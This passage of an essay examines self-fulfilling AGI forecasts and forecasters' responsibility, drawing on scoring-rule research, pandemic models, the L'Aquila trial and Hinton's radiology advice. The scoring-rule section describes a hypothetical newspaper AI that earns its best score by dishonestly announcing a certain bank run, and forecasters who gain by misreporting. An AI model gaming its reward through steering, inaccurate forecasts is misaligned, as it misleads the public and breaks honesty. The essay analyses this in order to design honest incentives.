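These cuts could also bring advanced AI slightly closer. In Citrini's example, half the money saved on wages goes to AI suppliers, who can use it to develop better models. But companies that cut staff too early and find that AI cannot do the work would have less reason to keep buying it.

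### Lenders and governments

Lenders could have fulfilled another part of the story by refusing credit to software companies, which would have caused some of the predicted defaults. Investors were already nervous about such lending. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found in *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* that since October 2025, four months before the essay, listed lending funds with many loans to software companies had done about five percentage points worse than those with few. But by July 2026, according to the bank's *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), worries about AI had not yet affected the loans themselves, and the extra interest that lenders charge for risk had recently fallen. The fall suggests that lenders did not believe Citrini, because they would otherwise have charged more.

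The essay's forecast could instead be self-defeating if it led governments to prepare, for example by planning payments to people who lose their jobs. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that the US tax agency already has payment details for most Americans and sent them money during the pandemic, so the main obstacle is political. A frightening story might help overcome it, but officials would have to take the story seriously, and a Federal Reserve governor dismissed the essay's conclusions within days. Employers can act on a forecast immediately and alone, while a government usually has to pass a law, so this kind of warning may start to fulfil itself before governments can respond.

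## Whether forecasters are responsible for the effects of their forecasts

Citrini called its essay a scenario, not a prediction, but investors probably sold shares because of it. When a forecast leads readers to lose money, change career or stay at home on election day, the forecaster may share the blame, or may owe them nothing more than an honest forecast. Saffron Huang and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about this over *AI 2027*. *Performativity Untangled* lists several similar recent disputes among philosophers of science about what scientists owe the public when their work helps make its own predictions come true.

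### The duty to be accurate

The simplest view is that a forecaster owes the public only accuracy. There is a good democratic argument for this view, because voters and governments should decide what to do about AI, and a forecaster who adjusts a forecast to get a better reaction takes part of that decision away from them. *Performative Paternalism*, a 2025 preprint, reports that critics make this argument about scientific models in general. They say that scientists who deliberately use a model to steer people impose their own values while appearing only to follow the science, which is "a serious threat to democratic decision making". Adjusting forecasts in this way also reduces trust, because readers who suspect it will discount honest forecasts too.

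Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate if published. In the earlier example of investors who wait for a forecast of 40%, both 20% and 70% were self-consistent. The forecast of 20% had the lower expected squared error, so a forecaster rewarded for accuracy would publish it. Publishing 20% makes AGI less likely than publishing 70% would, but the reward does not depend on whether AGI would be a disaster or would cure diseases.

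Squared error is an example of a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which honesty earns the best expected score as long as the forecast cannot affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens when it can. They imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance p of a run on a bank. Readers respond, and the true chance becomes

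p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast is then self-consistent at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table compares the squared error of these honest forecasts with that of two dishonest ones.

| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

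The AI gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast overstates the danger by about five percentage points, but it frightens so many depositors that the outcome becomes easy to predict. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% earn equal scores, although the bank usually survives after the first and usually fails after the second.

A forecaster can gain from dishonesty even when only one forecast is self-consistent. In Chan's model, suppose an event has a 30% chance and any published forecast moves the true chance halfway towards itself. Only 30% is self-consistent, and publishing it gives an expected squared error of 0.21. Publishing 0% lowers the true chance to 15% and the expected error to 0.15, so the forecaster gets a better score by saying the event cannot happen.

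Chan considers using audits to deter misreporting, since larger misreports are easier to catch. Suppose the right forecast is 30%, and the expected penalty is the squared distance between it and the published forecast, multiplied by some constant. The forecaster's best choice is to publish 20% if the constant is 1 and 29% if it is 10, and no finite constant brings it all the way to 30%. Combining audits with a flat salary does, because the forecaster then gains nothing by influencing the event. But the auditor has to know what the right forecast was, and Chan concedes that a wrong one may look just as plausible. This is a serious problem for AGI forecasts, because well-informed people's dates differ by decades.

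Better scoring rules offer limited help. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a yes-or-no event, if there is a known limit on how strongly people react to the forecast, some rule makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. In practice, using that rule might mean paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy at probabilities near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. No proper rule can do this in general when there are three or more possible outcomes, and a forecast of the year AGI arrives has dozens.

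In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If each trader is too small to affect the outcome much, nobody gains by steering it, and the market settles near a self-consistent forecast, meaning one that stays accurate after people react to it. If both 20% and 70% are self-consistent, which one the market settles near may depend on what the traders believed at the start. A market could therefore remove the forecaster's incentive to steer toward one of them without giving anyone a good reason to choose it.

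### Harm from error and harm from belief

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid considering consequences. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Concluding that a drug is not poisonous, for example, requires stronger evidence than concluding that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

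If failing to warn people about a dangerous AI system would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a forecaster who wants to minimise expected harm should warn them whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, so the same evidence could justify a warning in the first case but not in the second.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can publish probabilities and let others decide how much evidence is enough. A forecaster who says "12%", for example, leaves readers to decide whether to be alarmed. This is good advice for weather forecasts, but publishing a probability of AGI can change the true probability. Forecasters also make choices before they reach a probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes a survey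 in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Anyone who summarises that survey in one headline has to choose between these dates, which would affect a reader's career plans very differently.

*The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (Douglas 2003) argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent. A reckless person knowingly runs an unjustified risk, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. Scientists who refused this duty would need somebody else to oversee their work, and would lose much of their freedom. On this view, forecasters are responsible for the effects they could reasonably foresee. Kokotajlo could fairly say in April 2025 that he expected *AI 2027* to have little influence. He could not have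 said the same of *AI 2040*, because by then a million people had visited the *AI 2027* website and the vice president had read the forecast. *Performative Power in Science* treats the concentration of this kind of influence as a problem in itself.

Rudner was concerned with mistakes, but an accurate forecast can also do harm. If the newspaper correctly reports a 90% chance of a bank run, its readers are much worse off than if it had reported a 10% chance, which would also have been correct. A duty of care that covers only errors would not apply here.

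### Pandemic models

The best-studied recent example is Report 9, which a team at Imperial College London published on March 16, 2020. It projected that Covid-19 would overwhelm Britain's hospitals within weeks unless the government took drastic action. White calls the report pivotal in *How models change the world*. The government abandoned its previous strategy at once and adopted almost all of the recommended measures within days.

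*Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) traces the report's influence on scientific advisers, ministers and, more speculatively, the public. Before the report, the government's advisers had offered ministers a range of measures. Two days after first discussing the report, they made a single recommendation, to close schools. Some advisers may not have realised how far the expected demand for intensive care exceeded the number of beds until they saw the two plotted in one of the report's graphs. The public may have reacted to the report too, since people in many places reduced their contacts before any law required it.

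Far fewer people then died than the report had projected for a country without strict measures, and critics called the model too pessimistic. But the country had taken strict measures, so the lower death toll did not refute the projection. The criticism may still have done harm. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that doubts about the model were one possible reason why ministers rejected their advisers' call that autumn for a short second lockdown.

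The paper compares modellers to a doctor who tells a patient to expect a heart attack within ten years unless he stops smoking and drinking. If the patient changes his habits and stays well, nobody thinks worse of the doctor. People should therefore judge a model partly by whether it changed events for the better. But modellers should not build or choose a model for the sake of its effects, a rule the paper calls "no wishful modelling".

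This rule is sensible for AI forecasts too. It keeps hopes and fears out of the estimate but leaves forecasters responsible for their other choices, including when to publish, what to put in the title and which misunderstandings to try to prevent. The Imperial team had to draw some graph, and they could have considered how ministers would read it without making the model less honest. The rule doesn't settle what to publish when two estimates are equally correct, so an honest forecaster can then only publish both and explain that the outcome depends on which one people believe.

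### The L'Aquila trial

Reassuring forecasts can do as much harm as alarming ones. Small tremors had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when a government commission of experts met there on March 31, 2009. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy, and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists do not accept that reasoning. Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives testified that some of the victims would previously have gone outdoors for the night after a strong tremor, but stayed in bed this time because officials had reassured them.

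In 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. The prosecutors had accused the seven of assessing the risk superficially and falsely reassuring the public. Many scientists abroad protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, which the prosecutors had never disputed. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

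By Rudner's argument, the reassurance was wrong because a night outdoors is a minor inconvenience, and even a very small chance of a major earthquake could have justified it. The right message was that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible, and that anyone who felt safer outside should go there. The original verdict still set a dangerous precedent. An expert who risks prison for a missed disaster and nothing for a false alarm will raise the alarm every time, and people will soon stop listening. It is better to judge forecasters by the care they took than by the outcome.

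An official who announces that AGI is far away needs to be as careful as a company head who announces that it is near. If people prepare less because of the announcement, the official is partly responsible.

### People who act on forecasts

Forecasters often reply that other people made the decisions. An investor who bought or an employer who cut staff could have ignored the forecast. This defence is strong when the audience is an expert with time to check the claims, as Jane Street would be when reading Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay.

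The argument that people are responsible for how they react to a forecast is weaker when they cannot check what they are told. In an American elementary school in the 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified the children who were about to improve rapidly. In fact, they had chosen these children, about 20% of the school, at random. Eight months later, the chosen children had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates, though later research has generally found smaller effects. The teachers may have given some pupils more attention than others, but the responsibility lay with the researchers, because the teachers were relying on experts who had deceived them.

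The defence also fails when each listener acts reasonably and the result is still bad. In Merton's bank run, the depositors did nothing wrong by withdrawing. If anyone is to blame, it is the person who started the rumour or the regulator who left the bank exposed. Countries in an assurance game are in much the same position.

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, explain why it is hard to hold anybody responsible for the effects of a forecast. They use the term "process mistake" for treating something as outside one's influence when it isn't. Police departments, for example, use software to predict where crime will be high and send more officers there. The officers record more crime because there are more of them to see it. The software's developers may sincerely think they were only predicting, and the police may sincerely think they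 were only relying on a prediction. The recorded crime then matches the forecast, so nobody has a reason to look for a mistake. The same can happen with AI timelines when forecasters assume their forecasts don't affect investment and investors assume their investment doesn't affect whether the forecasts come true.

Another common defence, that the outcome would have happened anyway, reduces forecasters' responsibility but doesn't remove it. King and Mertens compare this to a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have. Whoever lit the bonfire was still careless and still caused the fire, but the harm is only the difference between that fire and the one lightning would have started. If public forecasts brought AGI forward by six months, the forecasters are responsible for six lost months of preparation, not for the existence of AGI. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van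 Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, see new responsibilities for developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers, which seems right. Blame doesn't have to add up to 100%, so an employer who cuts jobs too early can be fully at fault and the forecaster can be at fault too.

Forecasters can also be responsible for the effects of staying silent. When a forecaster says nothing, people go on acting on what they already believed, so silence has the same effect as publishing that older belief. If officials assume that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by some date and would act only at 40%, an expert who privately estimates 70% and stays silent helps keep them from acting. Silence also leaves public discussion to people with something to sell, and it gives an advantage to insiders, who can still invest on what they know. A forecaster may have good reasons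 to wait, such as finishing a plan that should accompany a warning, but waiting is also a choice, and the forecaster has to weigh it against publishing.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind the ImageNet breakthrough, told a conference in Toronto in autumn 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would obviously outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Those ten years have now passed, so the effects of his forecast are easier to judge than those of most AI timelines.

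Several surveys asked medical students whether AI was putting them off radiology. Sit and colleagues (2020) found that 49% of 484 British students were less likely to consider the specialty because of AI. In a survey of 322 Canadian students by Bo Gong and colleagues (2019), about one in six of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first, only a dozen or so people, said anxiety about AI would stop them from considering it. German students were calmer, and 83% of the 263 surveyed by Pinto dos Santos and colleagues (2019) did not expect AI to replace radiologists.

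These surveys recorded what students said about AI in general. They cannot show how many students had heard of Hinton, or which specialty they later chose. Many of the British students who were "less likely" to consider radiology would probably never have become radiologists anyway.

Training numbers show little sign of harm. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000. But the Royal College of Radiologists found that Britain had 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needed in 2024, and expected the gap to reach 39% by 2029.

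A forecast that deters students creates a shortage only if training places go empty. If three people apply for each place and one in six gives up, 2.5 applicants per place remain. In Britain, far more doctors apply to train in radiology than there are places, so the shortage of radiologists has more to do with how many places the government pays for and how quickly demand for scans has grown than with Hinton's forecast. The surveys support the claim that his forecast may have sent some good students into other specialties, but not that it caused the shortage.

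The harm would have been much greater if the people running the programmes had followed Hinton's advice. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school. If programmes with roughly 1,000 places a year had stopped admitting people in 2017, the country would have about 5,000 fewer radiologists by the end of 2026, and it would get no new ones until five years after the programmes reopened. A surplus would have been much easier to correct, because radiologists can retrain or move to related work. Rudner's argument therefore implies that Hinton needed very strong evidence before telling anyone to stop training them.

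Hinton was wrong partly because radiologists do more than read scans. Even if AI reads them better, radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and discuss findings with other doctors. In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate. The same article reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses AI extensively, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016.

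The correction was useful, but it came almost nine years after the advice. A student who had decided against radiology in 2016 would have been a specialist in something else by then.

### Election odds and turnout

Experiments on election forecasts offer better evidence of how presentation affects behaviour, because researchers can assign forecasts at random. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) compared two ways of reporting the same race, as a candidate's expected share of the vote or as the candidate's chance of winning. If a candidate is expected to get 55% of the vote and the typical error is about 4.5 points, the chance of winning is about 87%.

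People who saw the chance of winning were more certain who would win than people who saw the vote share, and some confused the two numbers. In a second experiment, participants played a game in which they could pay to vote and earned money if their side won. They were less likely to vote when they saw lopsided odds, but vote shares had no clear effect on whether they voted.

A game is a limited guide to real elections, because many people vote out of habit or duty. Before the 2016 American presidential election, well-known forecasters gave Hillary Clinton chances ranging from about 71% to 99%. The experiment cannot show whether these forecasts kept enough of her supporters at home to change the result. But it does show that two equally accurate presentations of the same estimate can lead people to behave differently. Forecasters who know this are responsible for which one they choose, even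 if they would never alter the estimate.

### Remedies and what they cost

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an event under each decision people might make. In the earlier example of governments that restrict AI once the forecast reaches 40%, no single number could be right. But a forecaster could publish both the 70% chance without restrictions and the 20% chance with them, and be right whatever governments did. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a Covid-19 example with the same structure. It also cites the UN climate panel, which forecasts temperatures for different levels of greenhouse gas emissions.

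Boeken and colleagues show that this is guaranteed to work only if the forecast affects the event solely through the decisions it lists. An AGI forecast also influences investors, recruits and rival laboratories. Covering just three levels of regulation and three of investment would take nine numbers, and nobody could check most of them, because only one combination will occur. A forecaster who wants restrictions could put the chance of AGI without them at 95%, and if governments then imposed restrictions, no outcome could prove the number wrong. The paper proves that ordinary scoring rules do not generally prevent this. Forecasters can instead be rewarded according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, but that requires agreement on what counts as a good outcome. Even an honest conditional forecast can be misrepresented once it is public, as the Imperial team found when critics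 dropped the condition from its projection.

Conditional forecasts are still probably the remedy that achieves the most for the effort involved. They take forecasters some extra work and give officials the information they most need. Sarma and colleagues observe that a bare 20% chance gives little indication of whether any particular action would change it, and recommend asking how timelines would shift under different investment or diplomatic choices.

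Scenario writers can do something similar by marking the points at which people could choose differently, as Huang wanted. This takes little effort and makes readers less likely to feel helpless, but it can slow a response when there is little time. Van Basshuysen and colleagues use the philosopher Jonathan Birch's account of the British pandemic advice. Birch thinks a single firm recommendation is appropriate in a fast-moving crisis, although it would be too pushy in normal times. AI forecasters who believe AGI is a year away may reasonably feel they are in such a crisis. They should then say they are giving advice, so that readers can separate it from the forecast.

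Publishing a full distribution takes almost no extra work, since most serious forecasters already have one. A hospital or university that reads "a 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2031 and 80% by 2045" can see that it must plan for early and late dates. The same institution might close a training programme if it read only "AGI in 2027". However, people misread probabilities, as the election experiments showed, and journalists will look for a single year for the headline. Forecasters can limit the damage by choosing that year themselves, saying whether it is the median or the most likely date, and leaving any other year out of the title.

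Disclosing financial positions matters because trading profits can easily outweigh any reward for accuracy. A fund with $1 billion in AI shares gains $10 million if its manager's forecast raises their price by 1%, whether or not the forecast is right. Aschenbrenner's fund was at least public knowledge, but OpenAI's role in the FrontierMath benchmark was initially secret. Sarma and colleagues report that the company paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced its new model's score.

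Disclosure alone may not help much. In experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when they had to disclose it, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and their listeners did not discount the advice enough. Sarma and colleagues go further and want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Such institutions would lose expertise, because the people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that build them. Complete independence is also hard to achieve. The RAND report itself states that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models wrote most of its first draft, which people then checked and revised.

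Correcting a forecast promptly costs little money but harms the forecaster's reputation, because changing a date looks unreliable. Sarma and colleagues rightly call such revisions a healthy sign, but their report also shows how easily corrections are missed. They write that Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, and cite the article in which the AI Futures Project had corrected that mistake. A correction therefore has to appear where people saw the original claim and reach them before they act, and Hinton's did neither for the students of 2016.

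Forecasters would have to carry out all of these remedies, but governments and companies can also rely less on forecasts by choosing policies that are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Sarma and colleagues suggest hiring technical experts, building the capacity to test AI systems, tracking trends and maintaining international forums. They would base security rules on demonstrated abilities and help for workers on observed job losses, though the agencies and benefit systems would have to exist beforehand. Such policies flatten the response function. For example, if a government would fund the same testing office at a forecast of 20% or 70%, no forecaster can start or stop that funding by publishing either number.

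This has drawbacks too. Money spent preparing for AGI is not available for present problems, and Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage an unmeasurable amount of research. If AGI is only a year or two away, many of the recommended institutions would not be ready in time. Some decisions also cannot wait for evidence or be made to suit every possible date. A country must decide now whether to build power stations that will open in six years, and a student must choose a specialty. People making these decisions still need a date to plan around, and anyone who gives them one should expect them to use it.
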